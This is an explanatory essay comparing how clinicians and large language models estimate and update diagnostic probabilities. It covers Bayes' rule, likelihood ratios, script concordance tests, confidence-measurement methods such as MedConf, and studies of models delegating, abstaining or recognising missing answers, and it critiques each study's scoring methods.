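A doctor's confidence should rise when a test supports the diagnosis and fall when it doesn't. To check this, researchers ask doctors how confident they are more than once in the same case. In a study by Meyer and colleagues, internists rated their confidence after each of four stages. In other studies, doctors estimate the chance of a disease before a test (the pretest probability) and again after seeing the result (the post-test probability). If researchers know how accurate the test is, they can calculate how far the estimate should have moved.

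### A positive test for a rare disease

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 American clinicians how likely someone is to have a disease after testing positive on an imaginary test for it. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000. The test's sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, is 100%, and its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, is 95%.

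In a group of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and all of them test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 5% also test positive, which is 4,995 false alarms. The chance is therefore

$$\frac{100}{100+4{,}995} = 0.0196$$

or about 2%. The clinicians' median answer was 95%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that works for any starting point. It uses odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. The post-test odds are the pretest odds multiplied by the test's likelihood ratio:

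$$LR^{+}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}} \qquad LR^{-}=\frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

Here $LR^{+}$ is 1/0.05 = 20, so a positive result turns odds of 1 to 999 into 20 to 999, which is again a probability of 2%. $LR^{-}$ is zero, so a negative result rules the disease out. Doctors can skip the arithmetic by using Fagan's nomogram, a chart from 1975. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) explains that they draw a line from the pretest probability through the likelihood ratio to the posttest probability.

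The estimates also have to fit together. If $p$ is the pretest probability, and $p_{+}$ and $p_{-}$ are the probabilities after a positive and a negative result, then

$$p = P(+)\,p_{+} + P(-)\,p_{-}$$

where $P(+)$ and $P(-)$ are the chances of each result. The pretest probability is an average of the other two, so it must lie between them. If a positive result would make a doctor more confident, a negative one has to make her less confident. An evaluator can check this without knowing anything about the disease.

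### What the clinicians estimated

Morgan and colleagues' other four cases described patients whom primary care clinicians often see. One was a 35-year-old smoker with a cough, a fever of 38.9°C and weak breath sounds on one side. Another was a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms who was due for a mammogram. The clinicians in the study were 290 residents, 202 fully qualified doctors, and 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The table gives their median estimates and the reference ranges, which a panel of physicians set from published research.

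| Disease and test | | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | Evidence | 25–42% | 46–65% | 10–19% |
| | Clinicians | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | Evidence | 0.2–0.3% | 3–9% | under 0.05% |
| | Clinicians | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart), stress test | Evidence | 1–4.4% | 2–11% | 0.4–2.5% |
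| | Clinicians | 10% | 70% | 5% |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | Evidence | 0–1% | 0–8.3% | 0–0.1% |
| | Clinicians | 20% | 80% | 5% |

Every median estimate is too high. These estimates could affect treatment, because 72.5% of the clinicians said they would prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia even after a negative X-ray. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports that 414 family doctors in Istanbul also gave estimates higher than the evidence supported in all six scenarios. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* (Cai, Ebell and colleagues, 2022) compared clinicians' estimates with a published risk score for flu and found that 56% were too high and 21% too low.

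Some of the gap may come from the reference ranges. The man in the urine case had foul-smelling urine but no pain. A positive culture would show bacteria in his urine, but under current definitions that isn't an infection in a patient without symptoms. A clinician who answered 80% may have been using an older definition. Many participants also worked in teaching hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker than average.

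### A wrong start or a wrong update

A doctor's post-test estimate can be wrong because her pretest estimate was wrong or because she adjusted it by the wrong amount. To separate the two errors, Morgan and colleagues divided each clinician's post-test odds by their pretest odds, which gives the likelihood ratio the clinician had in effect applied.

For pneumonia, most of the clinicians' error was there before the X-ray. Their estimate rose from 80% to 95%, which takes the odds from 4 to 19, a ratio of 4.75. The evidence supports a ratio of 2.6. If they had started at 80% and used the correct ratio, they would still have reached 91%. If they had started in the correct range and used their own ratio, they would have reached 61–77%, much closer to the correct 46–65%.

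The stress test shows the reverse, with clinicians treating a weak test as a strong one. Starting from a probability of 10%, the correct likelihood ratio (2.0 to 2.7) gives about 18–23%, but the median answer was 70%. For a negative mammogram, the clinicians' median ratio was 1.0, which means the result doesn't change the probability of cancer. That can't be right if a positive mammogram raises the probability, because a negative one must then lower it.

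The method is less reliable near the ends of the scale. A clinician who moves from 80% to 95% has a ratio of 4.75, while one who moves from 80% to 99% has a ratio of about 25, although the two might describe their certainty in the same words. Medians can also hide large differences. The median ratio for a positive urine culture was 9.0, exactly what the evidence supports, but the ratios for the middle half of the fully qualified doctors ranged from 3 to 147.

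### Why GPT-4 had the smaller average error

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same five cases 100 times each in October 2023 (*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, 2023). Its median answer on the imaginary test was the correct 2%. Its median for pneumonia before the X-ray was 72%, slightly better than the clinicians' 80% but still far above what the evidence supports.

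Rodman and colleagues scored GPT-4 and the clinicians by mean absolute error, the average distance between an answer and the midpoint of the reference range. GPT-4 had the smaller error in every case before the test and after a negative result. In the urine case before the test, its mean error was smaller (26.2 points against 32.2) even though its median answer (26%) was further from the midpoint than the clinicians' (20%).

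Clinicians can have a more accurate median answer than a model but a larger mean error. Suppose the right answer is 0.5%. Five clinicians say 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%, and five runs of a model say 22%, 24%, 26%, 28% and 30%. The median clinician is closer to the truth than the median run, but the clinicians' mean error is 32.5 points and the model's is 25.5, because the large errors of the 50% and 80% answers outweigh the small errors of the 5% and 10% answers. The real clinicians' answers were also widely spread, with a quarter of them at 50% or above, while half of GPT-4's answers fell between 20% and 30%.

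A narrow spread of estimates can also increase the error. After a positive urine culture, GPT-4 nearly always answered 90% or more, and its mean error was 87.8 points. The clinicians' mean error was lower, at 62.2 points, because some of them recognized that the patient had no infection and gave low estimates.

Mean error is a fair guide to what a patient can expect from one clinician or one run of the model, but it is less useful for judging who understands the disease better. The spread in the clinicians' estimates comes from disagreement among 553 people, whereas the spread in GPT-4's comes from randomness in a single system. A user who asked GPT-4 about the urine case five times would have got five similar wrong answers, with nothing to suggest they were wrong.

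### Newer models on the same cases

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) appear to have repeated these cases most recently, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They ran the cases 100 times on o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Its median estimate of the probability of pneumonia before the X-ray was 70%, almost the same as GPT-4's. But after a positive stress test, its estimate was 10.9%, within the reference range, while GPT-4's was 68.7%.

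Dividing the odds after each test by the odds before it shows how far each model moved. In this table, the clinicians' ratios are Morgan and colleagues' medians. The models' ratios are approximate because they are calculated from each model's median estimates before and after the test.

| Test result | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive chest X-ray | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
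| Negative chest X-ray | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Positive mammogram | 13–33 | 44 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Negative mammogram | 0.05–0.24 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Positive stress test | 2.0–2.7 | 21 | 86 | 2.3 |
| Negative stress test | 0.5–0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Positive urine culture | 9.0 | 9.0 | 26 | 51 |
| Negative urine culture | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Both models overreacted to the chest X-ray more than the clinicians did, whether the result was positive or negative. GPT-4's estimates for the stress test were inconsistent, because its median estimate of the probability of disease rose after either result, from 2.5% before the test to 68.7% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one.

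GPT-4's answer to the imaginary test shows that it could do the arithmetic. In the stress test case it had to supply the test's accuracy itself, and it may have used the wrong figure or not calculated at all. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a design that could distinguish between these two explanations. The researchers ask for the starting probability, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis and the updated probability in separate prompts. They can then compare the model's update with the one its own figures imply. Their questions concern whether a man or a woman is the doctor, but the design would work just as well for a stress test.

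In the urine case, o1-preview's mean error after a positive culture was 78 points and the clinicians' was 62, which doesn't fit Brodeur and colleagues' description of the model's performance as superhuman in every experiment. The model's improvement on the stress test is hard to interpret because Morgan and colleagues' answers had been public since 2021 and could have been in its training data. If it had memorized them, however, it should have done better on pneumonia.

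Newer models have worked through other cases in stages. In *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a team at Mass General Brigham reports on 21 models. These included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus and were tested on 29 vignettes, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*. The models did well at naming the final diagnosis from full information, but worse at listing possible diagnoses when they had little information. A well-calibrated model would be less confident in those early lists, but this kind of scoring can't show whether a model is less confident in them.

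Published cases also can't show whether a model's estimates suit individual patients. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the records of 660 hospital patients, for whom physicians had established the true diagnoses. Two older open models estimated each patient's chance of sepsis, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat. The average AUROC for separating patients who had a disease from those who didn't was 0.51 for the models' stated probabilities and 0.50, which is chance, for their token probabilities. The token probabilities were nearly the same for every patient, all between 0.323 and 0.337. A conventional statistical program trained on the same records did better on all three diseases.

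### Script concordance tests

Few clinical findings have a published likelihood ratio. The script concordance test, used in medical schools, doesn't need one. It gives a short case and a hypothesis, adds one new fact, and asks how that fact changes the likelihood of the hypothesis. For example, a doctor is considering a heart attack in a patient with chest pain, then learns that pressing on the patient's chest makes the pain worse. The usual answer scale has five points, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

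A panel of experts answers the same questions, and each answer earns credit in proportion to how many of them chose it:

$$\text{credit}(a)=\frac{\text{number of experts who chose } a}{\text{number who chose the most popular answer}}$$

If five of ten experts choose +1, four choose 0 and one chooses +2, those answers earn 1, 0.8 and 0.2.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports a test with 750 such questions from ten collections, nine of them previously unreleased. The comparison group was 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending (fully qualified) physicians. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The models often matched or beat the students but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. The final version, by McCoy and colleagues, appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, according to PC Med Project's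 *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*

AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the low scores to overconfidence. ICT&health's *Study* reports McCoy's view that the models gave trivial details too much weight and failed to update when the patient's information changed. Both are errors in how much the models revised their hypotheses. A script concordance answer records a shift in a hypothesis but not a rating of how likely the answer is to be right, so it can't show overconfidence measured as confidence minus accuracy.

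A more basic problem is that the scoring rewards agreement with the panel, even when the panel is wrong. Suppose the panel consisted of the clinicians in Morgan and colleagues' study, whose median estimate rose from 10% to 70% after a positive stress test. Most of them would presumably choose +2. A model that moved from 5% to 11%, as o1-preview did, would choose +1 at most and lose marks, although its answer would be right.

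The example with ten experts shows another weakness. Someone who answers "no change" without reading the question gets 0.8, while someone who correctly sees that the fact is decisive gets 0.2. Experts who disagree tend to spread their answers around the middle, so a test-taker can gain marks by avoiding the ends of the scale. A model that does badly on such a test may be updating too much, or it may just use −2 and +2 more often than the panel does.

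Experts disagree often enough for this to matter. *ER-Reason* (2025) built similar questions from real emergency department notes and describes its physicians' agreement as comparable to that in an earlier evaluation, where two physicians gave exactly the same score 54% of the time. In *ER-Reason*, two physicians annotated each step and a third settled their disagreements, so the final answer doesn't show how much they disagreed. For tests with known likelihood ratios, an evaluator could mark a model's answers against both the panel's answers and the published evidence. A model that loses marks only against the panel may still be updating its confidence correctly.

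### Revealing the case from 1% to 100%

In a real consultation, facts emerge gradually. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' confidence adjusts correctly as evidence accumulates. They used 171 synthetic patients from DDXPlus, 231 doctor–patient dialogues from MediTOD and 181 exam cases from MedQA with the answer options removed. The model saw the first 1% of each case (one exchange or one sentence), then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. At each stage it named a diagnosis, and the researchers measured its confidence.

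The study compared 27 ways of measuring a model's confidence. Ten use token probabilities, thirteen use agreement among repeated answers, and four involve asking the model about its own answer. All 27 ran on the open model Llama-3.1, but only 11 ran on GPT-4.1 because the others need access to a model's internal calculations.

Both models became steadily more accurate as they received more information. Ren and colleagues correlated confidence with accuracy across the six levels of information. Asking GPT-4.1 for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 gave correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 on all three collections. Token-based methods were much less consistent. For Llama-3.1, one that measures the average uncertainty about each token gave a correlation of 0.91 on the exam cases but only 0.14 on the synthetic patients.

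A high correlation here is weak evidence that confidence moves correctly. If accuracy rises from 10% to 60% and confidence from 90% to 95%, both in equal steps, the correlation is 1, but the model is overconfident by 80 points at the start and 35 at the end. A program that ignored the diagnosis and reported how many sentences it had read would also score close to 1. AUROC is more informative, and for GPT-4.1's stated confidence it was only 0.68 on the synthetic patients and 0.63 on the dialogues.

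Ren and colleagues explain why the other two kinds of measure, average token probability and agreement among repeated answers, can fail in medicine. In one wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", the model gave the first token, "Ant", a low probability. The rest of the phrase was almost certain after that token, which raised the average to 0.754. Agreement can mislead when the model has little evidence. A model told only that a patient has a fever may answer "flu" every time because flu is common, and its perfect agreement will look like confidence.

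### How MedConf works

The paper's own method, MedConf, makes the model check its diagnosis against a list of expected symptoms. The model first names a diagnosis. A search program then finds 15 passages about that disease in medical papers, textbooks and Wikipedia, and the model condenses them into a list of symptoms, each with a level of importance. Next, the model marks each symptom as supported by what the patient has said, contradicted by it, or missing. Finally, it reviews these marks and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. In the paper's example, the model diagnoses appendicitis in a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The fever is on the list, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so the confidence is 30.

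| Model and cases | AUROC, MedConf | AUROC, best other method | Correlation, MedConf | Correlation, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, DDXPlus | 0.722 | 0.670 | 0.968 | 0.870 |
| Llama-3.1, MediTOD | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.943 | 0.895 |
| Llama-3.1, MedQA | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.979 | 0.972 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | 0.795 | 0.682 | 0.936 | 0.989 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | 0.672 | 0.628 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
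| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.690 | 0.667 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

MedConf has the highest AUROC in every row, by about 0.05 on average. The size of the gain in the first row is uncertain because the paper lists MedConf's AUROC there as both 0.722 and 0.772. Ren and colleagues also say that MedConf consistently outperforms other methods on correlation, but on GPT-4.1 it never does better on that measure than simply asking the model for its confidence.

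Another experiment tested whether confidence stays stable when no new evidence arrives. The researchers added one or two exchanges that rephrased what the patient had already said. On average, Llama-3.1's stated confidence in a single case varied by 48% of its mean, compared with 12% for MedConf. So part of the rise in stated confidence over a consultation could be a response to more text.

Overlapping findings are often counted as separate evidence, and repetition is the extreme case. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that applies Bayes' rule after every reply from the patient, because a model that produces new confidence scores each time may disregard evidence from earlier replies. But multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each finding adds new information. Suppose fever and chills each have a likelihood ratio of 3 for some disease and always occur together. If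 the pretest probability is 10%, the two findings together should raise it to 25%, but multiplying by both ratios raises it to 50%. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) lists this double-counting among the errors that graders should look for.

Ren and colleagues also used each measure to decide when a model should stop questioning a simulated patient. Diagnostic accuracy was 36% with both MedConf and plain stated confidence, but consultations averaged 18 utterances with MedConf and 25 with stated confidence. The model stopped once its confidence passed a preset threshold, so a lower threshold might have shortened the stated-confidence consultations just as well.

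### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the information

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of appendicitis at 60% for each of two patients. The first has only described her pain, and a scan would move the estimate to 95% or 10%. The second has had every available test, and the results conflict. The doctor is equally unsure about both, but only the first would benefit from a test now.

Ren and colleagues conclude that medical confidence should reflect both whether the diagnosis is right and whether the information is complete. But well-calibrated confidence in the diagnosis already allows for missing information. Many people with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever don't have appendicitis, and a calibrated model would give appendicitis a low number for that reason alone. A separate measure of missing information is useful for showing whether asking more questions would help. MedConf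 combines the two in one score, so a user who sees a score of 30 can't tell whether the patient should answer more questions or whether the diagnosis is doubtful.

At each stage, an evaluator could ask the model for the probability that its current diagnosis is right and the probability that it will change that diagnosis after seeing the whole case. Scoring the first estimate requires the correct diagnosis, while scoring the second requires only the model's own final answer. If a model answers 60% and 5% when the patient has only described her pain, it is treating an uncertain diagnosis as almost final.

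The evaluator would also need to keep the list of possible diagnoses fixed, or a probability could change because the model had added another disease. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) does this by giving the model a set list, including "other", and requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. It measures separately whether the probabilities become more concentrated and whether the correct diagnosis becomes more probable, since the probabilities can also concentrate on the wrong disease. The researchers also repeat the request with the same evidence, with the list in a different order and with different wording. If a model's estimate moves by 10 points when the evidence hasn't changed, a 10-point move after a blood test can't count as a response to the result.

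## Does confidence guide what the doctor or the model does next?

A doctor who is 60% sure of appendicitis has to choose between operating, ordering a scan and asking a colleague. She can't yet know whether she is right, so she must rely on her confidence to decide when to stop investigating. Some researchers therefore study how clinicians act on their confidence as well as how accurate it is.

### What doctors do when they are unsure

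Aiyer and colleagues found mixed results on whether less confident doctors order more tests and refer more patients. In a 2023 pilot study of US hospitalists, who care for patients on hospital wards, the less confident ones ordered more tests, as did the less confident internists in the vignette study by Meyer and colleagues. But a 1992 study of consultation rates found that more confident doctors referred more patients to specialists. Researchers have linked unnecessary medication to underconfidence in intensive care and to overconfidence in medical students treating simulated patients.

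These results can all be true, because the same action can follow from confidence or doubt. A doctor may refer a patient because she is sure he needs a surgeon, or because she has no idea what is wrong. She may prescribe an antibiotic because she is sure of an infection, or because she can't rule one out. Workload also complicates the hospitalist result, because doctors on busy shifts tend to be less confident and may also order tests to save time.

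Most studies of real patients also lack an established diagnosis to compare with the doctor's. They can show that unsure doctors order more tests, but not whether those doctors order too many or whether confident doctors order too few. To judge that, we need to know how confident a doctor should be before she acts alone, which depends on how serious the possible mistakes are.

### A threshold from two costs

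Let $p$ be the chance that one's own answer is right, $W$ the cost of a wrong answer and $R$ the cost of a referral. A right answer costs nothing, and for now the specialist is always right. Answering costs $(1-p)W$ on average, so it is the better choice when that is less than $R$:

$$p > 1-\frac{R}{W}$$

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral and the specialist is always right, the confidence threshold for answering rather than referring is 90%. If the specialist is right with probability $q$, the expected loss from a referral is $R+(1-q)W$, where $R$ is the loss from the referral itself and $W$ is the loss from a wrong answer. The threshold then drops to $q-R/W$, which is 85% for a specialist who is right 95% of the time.

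The rule works only if the confidence estimates it uses are good. The two models from the scoring example are each right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A gives 80% confidence every time, while Model B gives 95% on its right answers and 75% on its wrong ones. In this example, a wrong answer carries a 100-point penalty and the specialist is always right.

| Total cost over 100 questions | Referral costs 10 (threshold 90%) | Referral costs 30 (threshold 70%) |
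|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Model A follows the rule | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Model B follows the rule | 200 | 2,000 |
| Refer only the 20 errors | 200 | 600 |

Model A can only answer everything or refer everything. Model B does perfectly when the penalty for referring is low, because its 75% confidence on the questions it gets wrong falls below the threshold. When the penalty is 30 points, that confidence is above the threshold, so Model B answers all of those questions and loses 1,400 more points than it needed to. Model B's metacognitive sensitivity makes good referrals possible, but because it is poorly calibrated, a threshold based on the penalties can fail to produce them.

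### Handing a question to a teammate

A model's stated confidence may only imitate how people express certainty in writing. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models' behavior instead of relying on their self-reports. This approach comes from research on animals, which can't rate their confidence, so researchers observe whether they decline hard trials.

Seventeen models first took an ordinary test of 447 science questions and 500 obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. In the Delegate Game, a model saw the questions again and could either answer each one or pass it to a teammate. The goal was for the two of them to get as many right as possible. The prompt included the teammate's record on 50 other questions.

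Delegating carried no penalty, so a model should have answered whenever it was more likely than the teammate to be right. If both are right half the time and their errors are unrelated, the team answers 50% of questions correctly when the model delegates at random, and 75% when it delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong.

A model could also do well by delegating questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore calculated how well a model's earlier success on a question predicted its choice to answer, after controlling for subject, length and other visible cues. For models whose token probabilities were available, the controls included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

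Many models still showed a significant correlation, but it never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better. Earlier success is a rough measure of confidence, because a model can be unsure and still guess correctly. When Ackerman instead used the spread of the model's token probabilities over the options, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

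The effect on the team's score was small. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above that of its better member, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member alone.

Ackerman found several possible reasons. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always favoured answering over delegating. Several models delegated questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Also, when models chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given in the first test.

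The models' explanations of these choices were unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1 gave its score on the 50 earlier questions as 22% in one explanation and 64% in another, although the prompt did not include grades for its answers.

One alternative explanation is that the possible answers compete with the "delegate" reply as the model writes, without any self-assessment. Ackerman tested this by making some models decide whether to delegate before they could answer. The effect shrank but generally remained.

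Ackerman also asked the models to rate their confidence directly. These ratings mostly followed surface cues more closely, and token probabilities less closely, than the models' choices in the game did. This may partly explain why *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found no significant self-knowledge in models' stated confidence. The apparent exception in that paper, mathematics, arose only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked how confident they were. But Ackerman didn't control for which questions other models find hard, so part of the correlation in the Delegate Game may come from the general difficulty of the questions.

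### Changing an answer without seeing it

Ackerman's second test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can predict which answer it would give, rather than how sure it would be. The model is shown a question from the first test and told, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong. It must choose a different answer without seeing the earlier one, so it has to work out which answer it would have given.

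Models change some answers whenever the wording of a prompt changes. To measure this baseline, Ackerman told them that their response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. The score is the increase in the share of answers changed from the baseline to the game, divided by the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the baseline and 50% in the game, it scores 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38.

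Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman then tested whether simpler strategies could explain the results of the models that reveal token probabilities. A model that picks at random would be right no more often than chance on the questions it had got wrong. One that picks an implausible option would avoid its original second choice, and one that adds noise would spread its probabilities more widely. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain.

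Even so, models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at first. A model that could reliably predict its own answers should most easily avoid the ones it had been sure of. The game is therefore weak evidence that models can anticipate their answers, and it is little help in judging whether confidence guides their choices.

### Does confidence cause a model to abstain?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence drives its decision to abstain or only accompanies it. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. The researchers calculated its confidence from its token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

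GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. According to the fitted curve, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence. Abstention fell gradually as confidence rose, and at 97% confidence the model would still abstain about 27% of the time.

But GPT-4o was poor at choosing which questions to skip. On the questions it answered, its accuracy was 69.1%, only 5 points above its accuracy on the whole set. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its rescaled confidence. If that holds for these questions, keeping only the 43% of answers it was most confident in would have given an accuracy of at least 80%. GPT-4o's token probabilities therefore contained much more information about its errors than it used when deciding whether to answer.

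By the threshold rule, this policy had little value. Compared with answering everything, GPT-4o avoided 229 errors by abstaining 566 times, or about 2.5 abstentions per error avoided. If each abstention is a referral to someone who is always right, the policy is worthwhile only when a wrong answer is more than 2.5 times as bad as a referral. If it is more than about 3.2 times as bad, referring all 1,000 questions is better still. The prompt may have encouraged the excess caution. It included an untrue warning that some questions might have no correct option, and advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

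To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They took its average activity on 25 questions where it was confident and subtracted its average activity on 25 where it was not. Adding this difference to the model's activity on other questions reduced its abstention rate from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

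This shows that the researchers could control abstention, but it is weaker evidence that confidence was the cause. They defined a "confident" question by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added may have included a direct push away from abstaining. They could have avoided this by taking the difference from the first round, when the model couldn't abstain. They also calculate that 67% of the effect came from probability shifting from abstaining to answering. But the model abstains when that option has the highest probability, so this shift is almost the same thing as the effect it is supposed to explain.

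In the last experiment, the models were prompted to abstain if their confidence was below a required level, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the required level rose, but it didn't follow the instruction literally. When its confidence was 80%, it should have abstained only if the required level was above 80%, but according to the fitted curve, it abstained half the time when the required level was 46%.

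The four models in the analysis had all shown some tendency to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues left out a Llama model that abstained on only 4% of questions. Gemma rarely abstained under the first wording of the instruction, so they tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made it abstain most often at the 100% level. A developer who tries only one wording could easily end up with a model that doesn't follow the instruction.

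Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. But it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. This fits the finding on Gemma 4 that stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer.

### Letting a program decide

Developers can also take the decision away from the model. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) gave 16 models two-part tasks whose parts needed different skills. A model's weak subjects were those where its accuracy on an earlier test was below its own median. Wang counted how often a model went ahead alone on a part from a weak subject and got it wrong.

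| Condition | Confident failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| No information | 60.0% |
| Model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| Model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| A separate program decides what to escalate | 14.3% |

Telling models where they were weak made no difference by itself, but telling them to act on the scores helped somewhat. Wang concludes that the problem is control, meaning how models use their self-knowledge, and recommends external constraints over better self-knowledge.

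The 76% cut in confident failures in the last row overstates the program's benefit. Escalated parts can't count as confident failures, so a program that escalated everything would bring the rate to zero with any model. The helper that received the escalated parts was right 50.2% of the time. When Wang included its results, the overall success rate rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a real gain but a much smaller one than the 76% cut suggests.

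The program also didn't identify particular mistakes. The model would otherwise have failed 61.3% of the parts the program escalated, about the same as its 60.0% failure rate across weak subjects. Wang reports that escalating by subject beat escalating by the model's confidence when both escalated equally often. But the measure counts only failures in weak subjects, which favors a program that escalates only in those subjects. A fair comparison would count every failure and include the helper's mistakes.

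Twenty people who took the same tests had no confident failures. But they had scored close to the maximum on the earlier test, so this is only weak evidence about whether people are better at recognizing when to ask for help.

### When the right option is missing

Medical exams nearly always include the right answer among the options. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) built a test called MetaMedQA, in which the right choice for 115 questions is "None of the above" and some other questions can't be answered. They tested twelve models and found large gaps in the models' ability to recognize the limits of their knowledge and to notice when a question couldn't be answered.

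Newer models do better, though not equally well at everything. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test with two OpenAI models:

| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognized | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognized | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5's confidence separated its right and wrong answers fairly well, but the model still failed to identify nearly half of the unanswerable questions. An evaluator who reported only AUROC would miss this failure.

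Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, ran a similar test on 500 questions from MedMCQA. They replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option on only 19.2% of the questions, and its mean confidence fell from 0.81 on the original questions to 0.69 on the altered ones. The researchers count every other choice as a hallucination and conclude that models fail to recognize missing evidence.

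However, the questions still contained the evidence needed to answer them. For example, if a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy and vitamin C is removed from the options, "insufficient information" is false, and so are the three remaining vitamins. A model that knows the answer has no true option to choose. The 19.2% therefore mixes models' failure to notice that the answer is gone with their reluctance to choose a false description of the problem. MetaMedQA avoids this by offering "None of the above", which is true when the answer is missing. An evaluator could measure how much the wording matters by giving the same model the same questions twice, once with "insufficient information" and once with "None of the above".

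The study also undervalues the fall in GPT-5's confidence. GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" for 38.2% of the faulty questions, twice as often as GPT-5, but it gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.8 on 42.8% of them, compared with 18.6% for GPT-5. A hospital that referred every question where the model abstained or gave a confidence of 0.8 or less would have caught 81% of the faulty questions with GPT-5 and 57% with GPT-4o. With GPT-5, however, the hospital would probably also refer many questions the model had answered correctly, because its mean confidence on the original questions was only 0.81.

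Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added cautionary notes to the original questions. The strongest note warned that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. GPT-5's accuracy was 82.8% without a note and 83.6% with the strongest one, and its mean confidence went from 0.81 to 0.80. The researchers present such steady confidence as a failure to account for uncertainty.

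Keeping its confidence nearly unchanged was the correct response for GPT-5. The notes removed nothing from the questions and accuracy hardly changed, so a calibrated model's confidence should hardly change either. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so lowering its confidence further would have made its calibration worse. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were overconfident with or without the notes, so the notes did not cause that fault. The notes even seem to have helped a little, since GPT-4o-mini's confident errors fell from 24.8% of questions without a note to 16.2% with the strongest note.

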